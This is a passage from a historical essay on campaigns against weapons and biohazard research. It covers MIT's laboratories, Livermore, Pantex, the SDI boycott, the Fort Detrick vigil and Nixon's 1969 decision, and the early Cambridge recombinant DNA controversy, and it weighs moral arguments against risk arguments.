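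Radical students objected categorically, telling MIT to have nothing to do with research aimed at killing people. Moderate students and professors complained that secret work violated the principle of free inquiry and that the laboratories were drawing talent away from problems such as housing and pollution. Much of the moderates' complaint was about what a university is for, so it would no longer apply if somebody else ran the laboratories. But many of the activists wanted MIT to keep the laboratories and give the engineers peaceful work.

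MIT's president, Howard Johnson, refused the moratorium and appointed a panel of students, professors and laboratory staff to review the two laboratories. Draper called it an "inquisition". The panel recommended more civilian research, less secrecy and no development of prototype weapons except in a grave national emergency. Every member thought Poseidon was improper for a laboratory connected to a university, but they disagreed about a vertical-takeoff aircraft. Most saw it as a way to speed up travel between cities. According to Time, Noam Chomsky, the linguist and antiwar campaigner, argued that the government would use it mainly to put down rebellions in countries under American influence.

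The faculty voted 450 to 11 to try the panel's recommendations. MIT's executive committee then ruled out new commitments to design weapons for operational use, but did not rule out research that might have defence applications.

The militants had far less support than that vote might suggest. The November Action Coalition, an alliance of about 25 radical groups in the Boston area, wanted MIT to end seven projects: MIRV, a helicopter stabiliser, an anti-missile system, a radar and three projects at the Center for International Studies (Magalif, 1969, *NAC Members to Occupy M. I. T. Offices Tomorrow*). A spokesman said the broader aim was to raise the cost of the Vietnam War to MIT and the government. The coalition could do this without persuading anyone at MIT that the research was wrong.

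On 5 November, 375 demonstrators picketed the building where engineers worked on MIRV. *Police Rout NAC Pickets In Protest at M. I. T. Lab* (Sternhell, 1969) reported that they pushed back three researchers who tried to go in and chanted over a professor who begged them in tears to declare victory and leave. Between 200 and 300 police officers then cleared the street. Fifteen demonstrators reported minor injuries, and the police reported one arrest. The laboratory had reopened by 9.45 that morning. A few weeks earlier the faculty had given Johnson a standing ovation for promising to call the authorities if there was violence, so the picket probably lost the coalition more sympathy than it gained.

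In May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then renamed after Draper, because the laboratory's work did not comply with the new policy. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory. MIT's vice president for research said in The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs* that Lincoln's research was "not so close to the hardware". Draper Laboratory became an independent non-profit corporation on 1 July 1973.

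This was a binding policy change, and protests clearly helped cause it. But the laboratory went on designing guidance systems for nuclear missiles. Trident I, which entered service in 1979, and Trident II, which followed in 1990, both used guidance from Draper. So did Peacekeeper, an Air Force missile that could carry up to ten separately aimed warheads, using the MIRV technology that the students had tried to stop.

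Independence may even have made this work easier. While the laboratory belonged to MIT, a standing committee, informally known as the "Morals Committee", checked its research proposals against the new policy. Doubts about Trident had delayed a proposal that the laboratory considered vital to its future. After the separation, no such committee reviewed its proposals. Morgan and colleagues list quicker decisions and the right to charge fees on contracts among the benefits of leaving.

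*Time* had predicted that moderates who objected only to weapons research at a university might accept a separation, but that radicals who wanted the research to stop would not. The November Action Coalition had already called MIT's talk of civilian work "nothing but a fraud". The laboratory's new director denied this in Sternhell's *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC* (1969). He may have been sincere, but civilian work needed a customer, and a later proposal for the laboratory to design mass transit systems failed because the federal government did not fund it. MIT also had obligations to the Navy under its two main contracts for Poseidon's MIRV system, which ran until September 1970 and December 1973, according to Carhart's *SACC, RLSDS confront Corporation* (1969).

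There is little sign that the protests turned employees against the work. The best-known departure was Draper's, and he disagreed with the protesters. He asked why MIT should "tear down what we've already built up" (*M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy*, The Harvard Crimson, 1969). He told the *New York Times* that MIT had fired him, and he later returned.

### Leaflets and a vote in Cambridge

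A gentler campaign followed at the laboratory's new headquarters near MIT. Every Monday, members of Ailanthus, a group that had grown out of a religious study circle, handed leaflets to arriving workers, hoping to persuade them that the laboratory should not design nuclear weapons. Some employees thanked them and others stopped to ask questions, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Endurance Marks Draper Lab Protests*. One December the police arrested 13 members for blocking an entrance. A member admitted that the group had not disarmed any warheads but said it had received encouraging responses. Joseph O'Connor, an official at the laboratory who later co-wrote its history, said that Ailanthus had changed nothing there.

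In November 1983 the people of Cambridge voted on whether to make their city a nuclear-free zone, which would have threatened the laboratory's work there. The proposal lost by 60 per cent to 40, although most observers had expected it to pass easily. Supporters of the laboratory had founded Citizens Against a Research Ban, a group whose name framed the vote as one on academic freedom rather than missiles. They raised money across the country, while employees campaigned locally. MIT's president and the Speaker of the House of Representatives also opposed the proposal.

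Even so, two-fifths of the voters supported banning the main business of a large local employer, despite a well-funded campaign against the ban. But Cambridge is unusually left-wing, so the proposal might have done much worse elsewhere.

The end of the Cold War hurt Draper Laboratory far more than any protest had. Its full-time staff fell from slightly over 2,000 in 1988 to 1,104 in 1995, as Trident II development finished and defence spending declined. The laboratory survived this too, and the Navy later awarded it a $2.2 billion contract for missile guidance, with 80 per cent of the work to be done in Cambridge, according to AFCEA's *Navy Contracts Weapon Guidance Systems*.

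### Blockades at Livermore

By 1982, Livermore and its older rival, Los Alamos in New Mexico, had designed every nuclear weapon in the American arsenal. The Livermore Action Group, which activists had founded in Berkeley the previous autumn, wanted to halt the design, development and testing of all nuclear weapons. This was its first step, according to TriCollege Libraries' *Livermore Action Group Collected Records*, and the group also hoped to demilitarise American society and share wealth more equally.

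At dawn on 21 June 1982, thousands of people gathered at the laboratory's gates for the fifth blockade since February and by far the largest. They sang "Give Peace a Chance", and some wore T-shirts reading "Stop the Bomb Where It Starts" (The Christian Science Monitor, *Why arms protesters in US turn to civil disobedience*). Stallone (1982), who took part, explains in *Blockading the Bombmakers* that the demonstrators entered the road in waves, so a new line formed whenever the police removed one. The police arrested well over a thousand people that month, and about a thousand more at a second large blockade in June 1983.

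The laboratory continued to design weapons. Within three months of the second blockade, the group adopted a new strategy meant to broaden public support (Haber, 1983, *Livermore Action Group Adopts New Strategy, Fall 1983*). Members thought the focus on civil disobedience had excluded people who were not ready to go to jail. This is a problem with the tactic rather than the moral argument, since a group can call weapons immoral without asking its supporters to get arrested. The group lasted only until 1985.

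Religious protesters kept going much longer. On Good Friday in 1985, about 500 people demonstrated at Livermore and police arrested 40, most for obstructing traffic. For the twentieth annual service, 150 people came to hear a nun preach and to follow the Stations of the Cross, which the organisers had adapted to the dangers of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Resister, a newsletter that supports jailed activists, counted 62 arrests, many of people kneeling in prayer. Someone who comes to bear witness on Good Friday can return the next year even if the laboratory has not given way, which helps the protest survive but also allows the laboratory to wait.

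One of the protesters' demands became policy in September 1992, when the United States began a moratorium on nuclear test explosions. The following year the Energy Department considered new tests, and security officers arrested at least 97 people at Livermore who wanted a longer moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *97 Arrested in Protest Over Nuclear Testing*. President Clinton extended the moratorium that July. A former Livermore blockader argued in Waging Nonviolence's *Livermore, thirty years on* (2012) that worldwide protests in the 1980s had created the conditions for a treaty against testing. He called his own group's contribution modest, which seems fair because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and collapsed in 1991, so Congress had much less reason to fear a pause.

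Livermore's scientists continued to work on weapons after the moratorium, but they could no longer explode one underground to find out whether it functioned. They relied instead on supercomputers, powerful lasers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

### A bishop's appeal to a bomb factory

The Livermore blockades were hardly designed to win over the employees whose cars they stopped, but Leroy Matthiesen, the Catholic bishop of Amarillo, Texas, addressed weapons workers directly. Pantex, 17 miles from the city, was a factory rather than a laboratory, and its employees assembled every American nuclear bomb. In August 1981 Matthiesen issued a statement against President Reagan's decision to build the neutron bomb, a weapon that kills mainly through radiation. In one sentence he urged workers to consider leaving their jobs. According to The Texas Observer (1981), he was the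 first Catholic bishop in the United States to call on Catholics in nuclear bomb plants to resign.

Matthiesen reasoned from just war doctrine, which had allowed people to defend themselves against unjust attack. He told the Texas Observer that there was no longer any defence against nuclear weapons. He was well placed to make the appeal because he had spent ten years as pastor of a church near the plant's entrance. He knew that the area was conservative and his position unpopular, though the first few letters he received supported him.

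No mass resignation followed the bishop's appeal. Pantex had about 2,400 workers when he made it and 2,500 a year later, according to Holley (1982), in *How Much Is Enough?*. These totals could hide some resignations, because the plant was expanding and could replace people who left. But it was a bad time to give up a job, as national unemployment had reached 9.8 per cent and two other plants in the area were about to close, leaving about 262 people out of work. A worker could have agreed with the bishop and still stayed because his family needed his wages.

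Other opponents of Pantex had recently sued the Energy Department to make it produce an environmental impact statement, a public study of how the plant might affect its surroundings. In June 1981, two months before the bishop spoke, the Texas Observer reported that the department had agreed to produce the study in 1982. In return, the opponents dropped their suit and gave up the right to seek an injunction against the plant's expansion. Samuel Stratton, a New York congressman who supported the plant, feared the study could still lead to a shutdown.

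The government therefore made a concession in response to the environmental argument but not to the moral appeal. To get it, however, the opponents gave up their best chance of stopping the expansion. The bishop had also asked for much more, since the department could keep assembling bombs after publishing a study but not without workers.

### The physicists' boycott

University physicists had much less to lose by refusing weapons work. In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to defend the country against nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. Two years later SDI officials began an aggressive campaign to recruit academics and quickly received about 3,000 inquiries. Professors at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge neither to seek nor to accept the programme's money.

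By October 1985 the pledge had spread to more than 40 campuses, and a majority of the physics faculty had signed it at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). Within a year, 6,500 scientists had signed. They included 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to John Kogut, a physicist at Illinois, in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*.

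Scientists could sign the pledge for different reasons. Its text, reproduced by the American Physical Society, called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and of "dubious scientific validity". Kogut wrote in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the overriding reason for the boycott was that SDI would increase the chance of nuclear war while offering only imaginary protection. The risk he described came from how governments might react to SDI, not from anything in the signers' laboratories. David Mermin of Cornell said in Physics Today (1985) that every application for funding would signal to Congress that scientists endorsed what he considered a dangerous fantasy.

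Supporters of SDI also made moral arguments. About 90 scientists signed a statement arguing that it made moral as well as common sense to protect people from a nuclear attack, according to Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics* (1986). A scientist who believed the shield would work could think it immoral not to build it. The technical objection mattered so much because, if it was correct, the shield would protect nobody and this moral argument would fail.

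Petitions can exaggerate agreement, since some people sign to please their colleagues. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina, who had been MIT's vice president for special projects in 1969, shared the signers' concern about SDI but warned against pressuring colleagues. A poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society offers a partial check. Physics Today (1986) reported that they opposed SDI by nearly two to one, and that 67 per cent thought it very unlikely that the shield could defend the whole population. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the programme, paid for the poll, but the random sample makes it unlikely that opposition was merely a product of the petition.

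The pledge was a much larger refusal than anything at MIT or Pantex, but its signers risked less. Most had never worked on SDI and could look for money elsewhere. A Pantex worker who quit lost his wages, just as an AI company's employee who refuses military work today may lose a job. Some people in industrial and government laboratories did dissent in public. In June 1986 a group of them sent *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which expressed serious concerns about SDI. The signers included Ken Thompson, who co-wrote the Unix operating system, and Robert Wilson, a Nobel laureate in physics.

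Roy Woodruff resigned as head of Livermore's weapons design programme in 1985 because he believed that Edward Teller, the laboratory's most famous physicist, had misled officials about the progress of an X-ray laser for SDI. Woodruff objected to the exaggeration but did not think weapons research was wrong.

Both supporters and opponents of SDI told the Los Angeles Times that the boycott was unlikely to cripple the programme. The opponents hoped instead to make Congress slow the programme's funding. Congress repeatedly gave SDI less than Reagan requested, but it was also worried about budget deficits and arms-control treaties. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the programme lost its main purpose, and the Clinton administration reorganised and shrank it in 1993.

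### The neighbours' campaign

People in the town of Livermore had meanwhile begun a different campaign against the laboratory, founding Tri-Valley CAREs (Communities Against a Radioactive Environment) in 1983. The group wanted the government to clean up the laboratory's pollution, keep dangerous materials away from houses and stop developing nuclear weapons. The government could meet the first two demands without closing the laboratory.

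Solvents had leaked from the laboratory into the groundwater, and in 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency added the site to its Superfund list of the country's most polluted places. It added the laboratory's explosives testing ground in 1990. The laboratory has spent decades pumping up groundwater and removing the solvents. Investigators also found more plutonium in the soil of a nearby park than fallout from bomb tests usually leaves, although health officials concluded that the amounts were too small to be dangerous. Tri-Valley CAREs pressed for a faster and more thorough clean-up, but federal law would have required a clean-up even without protests.

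After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the Energy Department decided to build a laboratory at Livermore for research on dangerous microbes such as those that cause plague. It was to operate at BSL-3, the second-strictest of four containment levels. Tri-Valley CAREs sued in 2003, arguing that the department had not properly studied the dangers to people nearby. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the department had to consider the possibility of a terrorist attack. The department revised its study and opened the laboratory in 2008. The group sued again and lost its appeal in 2012. Its lawsuits delayed the research and led to a fuller analysis of the risks, but did not stop the research or move it elsewhere.

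In a larger change, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the weapons laboratories, announced in September 2012 that it had removed all the nuclear material at Livermore, including plutonium, that required the highest levels of security. Smaller quantities stayed for research. Tri-Valley CAREs had campaigned for the removal and had pointed out how close the houses were. The agency said the removal was part of a plan to keep such material at fewer sites and spend less on guarding it. Guarding costs had risen because the government tightened its security rules after 2001. A mock attack in 2008 had also exposed weaknesses in Livermore's defences.

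The neighbours wanted the plutonium removed, but so did the government, which wanted to save money. The removal is therefore weak evidence that protest works. The campaign may have made the government act sooner or made the decision harder to reverse. People living near the sites that received the plutonium may not have considered the move a victory for safety.

Livermore's physicists kept designing warheads, while colleagues elsewhere handled most of the plutonium. Similarly, a moral protest at MIT moved a laboratory out of the university without stopping the weapons work. That move satisfied people who objected to the laboratory's presence at MIT, and moving plutonium away from Livermore removed a danger to the town, but neither change could satisfy people who thought the weapons themselves were wrong.

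### Law, secrecy and jobs

Safety arguments changed where and how people worked at Livermore, but they may have succeeded because of the law rather than because they persuaded more people. Since 1970 federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of their major projects, and citizens can sue them for failing to do so properly. This allowed opponents of Pantex and of Livermore's microbe laboratory to sue. No comparable law lets a citizen stop a weapons project because it is immoral. The environmental law also limits what safety campaigners can win, since it generally requires an agency to examine a project's dangers but not to abandon the project.

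Secrecy gave the safety campaigners another advantage. Neighbours can test soil and water, and environmental law makes the government publish much of what it knows about pollution, whereas outsiders cannot see the design of a new warhead or freely discuss it with employees. At MIT, secrecy had instead helped the critics of weapons research, because many professors who could accept such research still disliked secret work at a university.

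The need for a job partly explains why so few employees left, but many weapons scientists could have found other work, and many sincerely believed that their weapons prevented war. A leaflet about the horror of nuclear war will not persuade someone who thinks he is preventing it. Safety campaigners, by contrast, can sometimes work with employees, because radiation and solvents threaten employees first. Tri-Valley CAREs, for example, helped sick workers from the laboratory apply for federal compensation, which they could accept without renouncing their careers.

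President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in the same month as the MIT pickets, but no president has been willing to end the nuclear weapons programme. The government thought it needed nuclear weapons more, which probably matters more than any difference in the protesters' slogans. The failure of moral protests at nuclear laboratories is therefore a poor guide to how such protests would do against research that a government values less.

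Some people also take part in both the moral and the safety campaigns. On 6 August 2025, the eightieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, about 100 protesters gathered at Livermore's gate, and nine of them blocked the entrance. Kelley and Yundt (2025), in *Nine people block entrance to Livermore Lab*, praise the speakers, who included a specialist in energy and the environment and a member of Veterans for Peace. Marylia Kelley and Scott Yundt are both from Tri-Valley CAREs, the group that took the laboratory to court over safety. Some of Livermore's neighbours believe the laboratory endangers their town, but would still protest if it did not.

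## Biological weapons research and its end in 1969

Fort Detrick, an Army base in Frederick, Maryland, began developing biological weapons in 1943. It lost that main purpose in November 1969, when President Nixon renounced the weapons and limited the research to defence. By then pacifists had spent 21 months protesting outside the base, and an accident at another Army site had killed thousands of sheep. Supporters of the moral argument and of the risk argument can therefore both claim credit for the change. No protest has closed the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons.

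### The vigil at Fort Detrick

The Fellowship of Reconciliation, a pacifist organisation, started the vigil on 1 July 1959 and planned for it to last five days, according to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Appeal and Vigil at Fort Detrick Collected Records*. It lasted until 30 March 1961. Many of the participants were Quakers, and some had already protested against nuclear weapons. Lawrence Scott, the project's director, had helped to plan civil disobedience in Nevada in 1957, according to the same collection's *Lawrence Scott Papers*. Albert Bigelow had tried to sail a small boat, the *Golden Rule*, into the Pacific nuclear test zone.

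The protesters asked the government to abandon biological weapons and turn the fort into a world health centre, the *Peace Action Center Records* in the Swarthmore College Peace Collection show, so safer laboratories would not have satisfied them. They made arguments about risk as well as morality. In the Quaker weekly *Friends Journal* (1959), Nancy Negelspach warned that a palmful of botulinum toxin could wipe out humanity in a few hours, then described the vigil as an occasion for penitence and patient waiting on God. A palmful may well contain enough lethal doses, but the toxin does not spread from person to person, so someone would have to deliver a dose to everyone on earth. She feared a war, as many of the later protesters at Livermore did, rather than a leak from the base.

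Anthrax caught at work at Fort Detrick killed a microbiologist in 1951 and an electrician in 1958, the year before the vigil began. The Army kept the causes of their deaths from the public for years, so a campaign about safety would have had little evidence to use. The staff also worked hard on containment. Vogel (2021), in *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War*, a history of the scientists at Detrick, describes the base's safety technology as one of the programme's major legacies to civilian science. Sealed cabinets protected the people who handled the germs, and indirectly the town, but not the people the Army might one day attack with the weapons.

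The vigil did not change policy, and the Army went on developing biological weapons for more than eight years after the vigil ended. The Swarthmore collection's short history of the vigil mentions no resignations, but a few quiet departures would be easy to miss at a secret laboratory, where people who left could not freely explain why. Waldman, Richards and Walker (1967) later analysed the vigil alongside another protest, in which activists planted a tree inside the base. Charles Walker had taken part in the vigil, so its organisers evidently thought there was something to learn from it.

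The Fort Detrick vigil may have helped the peace movement more than it hurt the laboratory. When it ended, participants founded the Peace Action Center in Washington. In *Revolutionary Nonviolence*, Wildflower (2022) recalls that a member of her Quaker meeting in Michigan travelled to join the vigil, and that her family took its children to a silent vigil at the Pentagon in 1960. Several of the teenagers who went later worked for peace in Philadelphia with some of the Fort Detrick organisers.

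Theodor Rosebury, a microbiologist at Columbia University, was the best-known scientist to turn against the programme, and he did so long before the vigil. In 1942 he and his colleague Elvin Kabat suggested in a report that the microbes notorious for infecting laboratory workers would be promising weapons. Rosebury worked at Detrick during the Second World War, but by January 1948 he was lecturing in New York on "Bacterial Warfare and the Problem of Peace", and he became one of the programme's leading critics.

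Few of his colleagues followed him. Vogel shows that the profession and the programme were closely connected. Prominent microbiologists had organised the research, several presidents of their professional society had links to it, and some of the Army's scientific advisers helped to discipline dissenters. Critics outside the programme had to argue about research whose results they were not allowed to see.

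### The sheep in Skull Valley

On 13 March 1968 an Air Force jet sprayed 320 gallons of VX, a nerve agent, over Dugway Proving Ground, the Army's testing range in the Utah desert. VX is an oily liquid that evaporates slowly and persists for weeks in cold weather. One of the jet's two tanks malfunctioned, so the plane kept releasing VX as it climbed. The weather then changed, according to slides by the Washington Poison Center, and the wind carried the agent towards Skull Valley, where sheep were grazing.

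The sheep began to die the next day. Axios' *Flashback* (2024) reports that about 6,400 died within a week and another 600 had to be slaughtered because they could no longer move or eat. Other accounts give a total of about 6,000. No people died, probably because the sheep swallowed VX with the plants and snow they ate.

Scientists who rushed to the valley first suspected poisonous plants. Dugway officials told reporters that nobody had tested chemical weapons there in the relevant period. *That Time the Military Accidentally Killed Thousands of Sheep With a Nerve Agent* (2026) recounts that this denial lasted a week. On 21 March, Senator Frank Moss of Utah released a Pentagon document that confirmed the test. The Army then investigated and produced more than 1,000 pages of findings, including probable traces of nerve agent in the area. It paid the main rancher for his animals but did not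 admit fault.

The ranchers wanted compensation and an end to clouds of nerve agent drifting over their land. They did not need to call chemical weapons immoral, and Utah's politicians could support them without opposing the Army's mission. For decades afterwards, people in Utah cited the sheep deaths and the government's false assurances about fallout from nuclear tests at public hearings as reasons to distrust the Army.

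Even so, the accident did not immediately cause a national campaign. Nearly a year later, Richard McCarthy, a congressman from Buffalo, New York, saw an NBC television report on the sheep. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Americans then knew almost nothing about the stockpiles of chemical weapons or the dangers of moving them. McCarthy prompted congressional hearings, which began in May 1969. People learned that the Army planned to send about 27,000 tons of old chemical munitions across the country by rail and sink them in the Atlantic. In July, a nerve agent leak on the Japanese island of Okinawa, then under American control, injured more than 20 Americans.

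This alarm led to a defence bill, signed by Nixon on 19 November 1969, that restricted the transport and open-air testing of lethal chemical and biological agents. Before the Army could move or test them, the defence secretary had to find that national security required it, the Surgeon General had to review the danger to public health, and Congress had to be notified. The Army could keep its weapons and laboratories as long as it handled the agents more carefully, which is the kind of policy change that people who object to risk ask for.

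### The review

Six days later Nixon went much further, but only with biological weapons. His decision followed a review that had begun before the Okinawa leak. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had requested it in April 1969 in a memorandum to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, who ordered it on 28 May. Laird was worried about the programmes themselves, but he also warned that the administration would face growing criticism from inquiries in Congress, and he mentioned McCarthy's. Nixon later said that there had been no comparable review for more than 15 years.

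The declassified record is therefore good evidence that public alarm helped start the review. The sheep deaths contributed to that alarm, although a chemical weapon had caused them and Fort Detrick worked mainly on biological ones. Officials, reporters and protesters all used the abbreviation CBW, for chemical and biological warfare, so an accident with one kind of weapon brought both under scrutiny.

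The Vietnam War added to the pressure. American forces were spraying herbicides on forests and crops there and using tear gas against enemy fighters. Kramer (1966) reported in *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers* that two Harvard professors, Matthew Meselson and John Edsall, had collected more than 5,000 scientists' signatures on a letter to President Johnson. The letter asked him to stop using chemical weapons in Vietnam and to declare that the United States would not be the first to use chemical or biological weapons in any war. These requests concerned the use of weapons in war, so Johnson could have granted them without closing any laboratories.

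Foreign criticism also mattered. The United States had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but had never ratified it. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, wrote to Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the government did not settle its position. He hoped it would decide to ratify the protocol, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, which summarizes declassified documents.

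Meselson, a molecular biologist who knew Kissinger from Harvard, gave the administration a different kind of argument. He has often recalled that when he visited Fort Detrick as a government consultant in 1963, an officer told him germs were a cheaper way to kill than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that the United States should therefore want nobody to have them. It could already destroy any enemy with nuclear weapons, so germs added little to its strength, but they could give a poor country the power to kill on the same scale. In September 1969 he privately circulated a paper on the Geneva Protocol that the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists among the key documents behind the decision.

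Officials reached a similar view of the weapons' value. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group assessed chemical and biological weapons separately in *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), its report of 10 November to the National Security Council. The group noted that keeping lethal biological weapons might help to deter an enemy from using its own. But it also noted that nobody could be sure of controlling the affected area, and that the United States did not seem to need the weapons to deter a biological attack. Germs also take days to make people ill, so they are of little use for stopping an advance quickly. Military opinion was divided, however, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to keep an offensive programme.

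### Why nerve gas survived

On 25 November, Nixon announced that the United States would give up all use of biological weapons, even in retaliation, destroy its stocks of them, and limit its research to defence. He also promised not to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first, but kept the nerve agents so that the country could retaliate with them. The promise did not cover the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam.

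This difference is the best evidence about which argument mattered most. If the dead sheep had decided the matter, Nixon would have given up nerve agents first, and if the criticism over Vietnam had decided it, he would have stopped the spraying. Military value explains why he abolished only biological weapons more easily than moral revulsion does, since the revulsion applied to both kinds of weapon. The Soviet Union had a large chemical arsenal, and American commanders in Europe thought they needed to be able to answer a gas attack with gas. They had no such plan for germs. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, recalled that when he asked whether the country should keep a few biological weapons as a deterrent, Nixon replied, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

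The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which put the decision into effect, begins by replacing the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" in official use with "Chemical Warfare Program" and "Biological Research Program". Because the old term covered both kinds of weapon, it had allowed anger about nerve gas to spread to biological weapons. Separate terms would make it harder for relief about the biological decision to turn into a demand to give up nerve gas too.

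*Biological warfare*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, complicates the idea that the weapons were useless, since secret field trials had shown that they could kill on a massive scale. The reviewer finds it plausible that Nixon wanted to mislead other countries into thinking the weapons were not worth the effort, because American planners feared that hostile governments would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb". The trials do not undermine Meselson's argument, which depended on the United States already having better weapons, not on biological weapons being ineffective. The United States would have had little reason to fear other countries' biological weapons if they could not kill large numbers of people.

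The argument that the weapons were useless also depended partly on the moral one. Nixon was sure that the country would never use its germs, and part of the reason must be that people had long thought of disease as an especially vile weapon. A president who ordered an epidemic would have faced horror at home and abroad. Campaigners who sustained that horror, as the people at the vigil did, made the weapons less usable and so less valuable. It is impossible to measure their contribution, and the documents show no sign that anyone in the review was thinking about the vigil.

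In public, Nixon gave what sounds like a risk argument. He spoke of the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and of the danger of global epidemics. He was describing the danger of using the weapons in a war, not safety problems at Fort Detrick. Soldiers also disliked weapons they couldn't control, so worried citizens and generals could both accept his reason. The announcement was popular in the United States and abroad, and Nixon gave up very little by making it.

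The military explanation fits the decision on toxins less well. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, such as botulinum toxin, and they cannot cause an epidemic. Nixon's statement did not mention them, and members of Congress objected to the omission. Meselson circulated another paper, "What Policy for Toxins?", in January 1970. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep toxins, and Laird was willing to keep those that chemists could make without bacteria. In February Nixon renounced all of them. The government would have found it awkward to explain why it needed a factory for bacterial poisons after giving up germ warfare, so its reputation seems to have mattered more than the toxins' military value.

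The government probably decided which programme to end mainly by how little use it had for the weapons, though public alarm did most to bring the question to the president. Vogel argues that scientific critics from outside the programme also contributed to its end. Meselson is the clearest example, although he succeeded partly because he could tell the government that abolition was in its own interest. Without the sheep deaths and the hearings, the programme might have continued for years because nobody senior had asked what it was for. The risk argument therefore played an important part, but this is weak evidence that a similar accident would end research a government still valued, since the Army kept its nerve agents for decades after they killed the sheep.

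In 1971, ten years after the last members of the vigil had left the gate of Fort Detrick, Nixon announced that much of the site would become a centre for cancer research. This was close to what the vigil had requested. The Army kept a laboratory there to study defences against dangerous germs. A pacifist could accept that work if it really was defensive, but people still had to handle the germs, and Nixon's order allowed research into offensive methods where the defence required it.

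The argument that biological weapons are useless also works only if the government that owns them believes it. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme.

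## Gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77

The biologists who wanted a new laboratory at Harvard in 1976 worked with recombinant DNA, often by splicing a gene from another organism into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the gene as it multiplies, so scientists can study the gene or use the bacterium to make a substance such as insulin. Few people could object to those aims as pacifists had objected to germ warfare, and most of the argument was about what might escape from the laboratory.

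The usual bacterium was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), many strains of which live in the human gut. If a strain carrying a gene from a tumour virus infected a laboratory worker, the worker might take it home. Nobody knew whether this could happen or whether it would hurt anyone.

### The scientists' own alarm

Molecular biologists worried about the research before the public had heard of it. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student working with the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, told a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York about a planned experiment with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that the microbiologist Robert Pollack then telephoned Berg and urged him not to use a carrier that could grow in gut bacteria. Berg consulted his colleagues and postponed the experiment.

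In 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking the whole field to postpone certain experiments, and the field complied. The following February they met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume. *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025) counts 155 participants, including 16 journalists, three lawyers and one medical ethicist. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes the purpose as reviewing the science and finding ways to deal with "potential biohazards". After three days the participants agreed to end the moratorium and work under safeguards.

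This pause was the largest refusal of work in the dispute, and it happened before anyone picketed. It was a mild form of employee defection, since the researchers stopped together, kept their jobs and meant to start again. They had not expected the pause to raise suspicion, but Robert Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the city's rules for private companies, told Cambridge Day (2026) that people took it as an admission of guilt. They assumed that scientists would not accept limits on harmless work.

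NIH, the government's medical research funder, turned the Asilomar advice into guidelines with two kinds of barrier. Physical containment ran from P1 to P4. A P3 laboratory had restricted access and low air pressure, so that air flowed in rather than out, and P4 added airlocks, showers and treatment of waste and air. Biological containment meant using microbes that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. The EK2 level, for example, required a specially weakened strain of *E. coli*.

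### A notice in the small ads

Harvard planned to turn two rooms of its Biological Laboratories into a P3 facility, with $500,000 from NIH. The city required a public meeting about the construction, so in February 1976 the university put a short notice in the classified section of the *Cambridge Chronicle*. Few people came to the meeting. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the notice had mentioned animal cells, tumours and viruses but not recombinant DNA.

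Several Harvard biologists already opposed the plan on safety grounds. Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors might become infected, and Carroll Williams said he would move his offices if the university built the laboratory. Hubbard's husband, the Nobel laureate George Wald, also objected. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA* (1976), an editorial, complained that the building was antiquated and infested with ants, which probably undermined assurances that the rooms would be sealed. Some of the worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch a Harvard committee review the project. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly newspaper, put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover.

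One of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed the article. Vellucci had been fighting the universities for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for a car park. He later said that constant pressure on the universities was useful because they could be very helpful to the city. His concern about health was probably sincere too, since his supporters lived among the factories of East Cambridge and he suspected that his own father had died of a disease contracted at work. Still, a mayor on better terms with Harvard might have left the matter to its committees, so the risk argument alone doesn't explain the hearings.

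Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that had grown out of the antiwar movement, gave him local details. Its members warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre. That spring its MIT chapter had surveyed 150 technicians, students and other laboratory workers, and linked the new hazard to old complaints such as poor safety training and the lack of clean places to eat. As at Livermore, a safety campaign could appeal to employees without asking them to renounce their work.

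### The hearings and the moratorium

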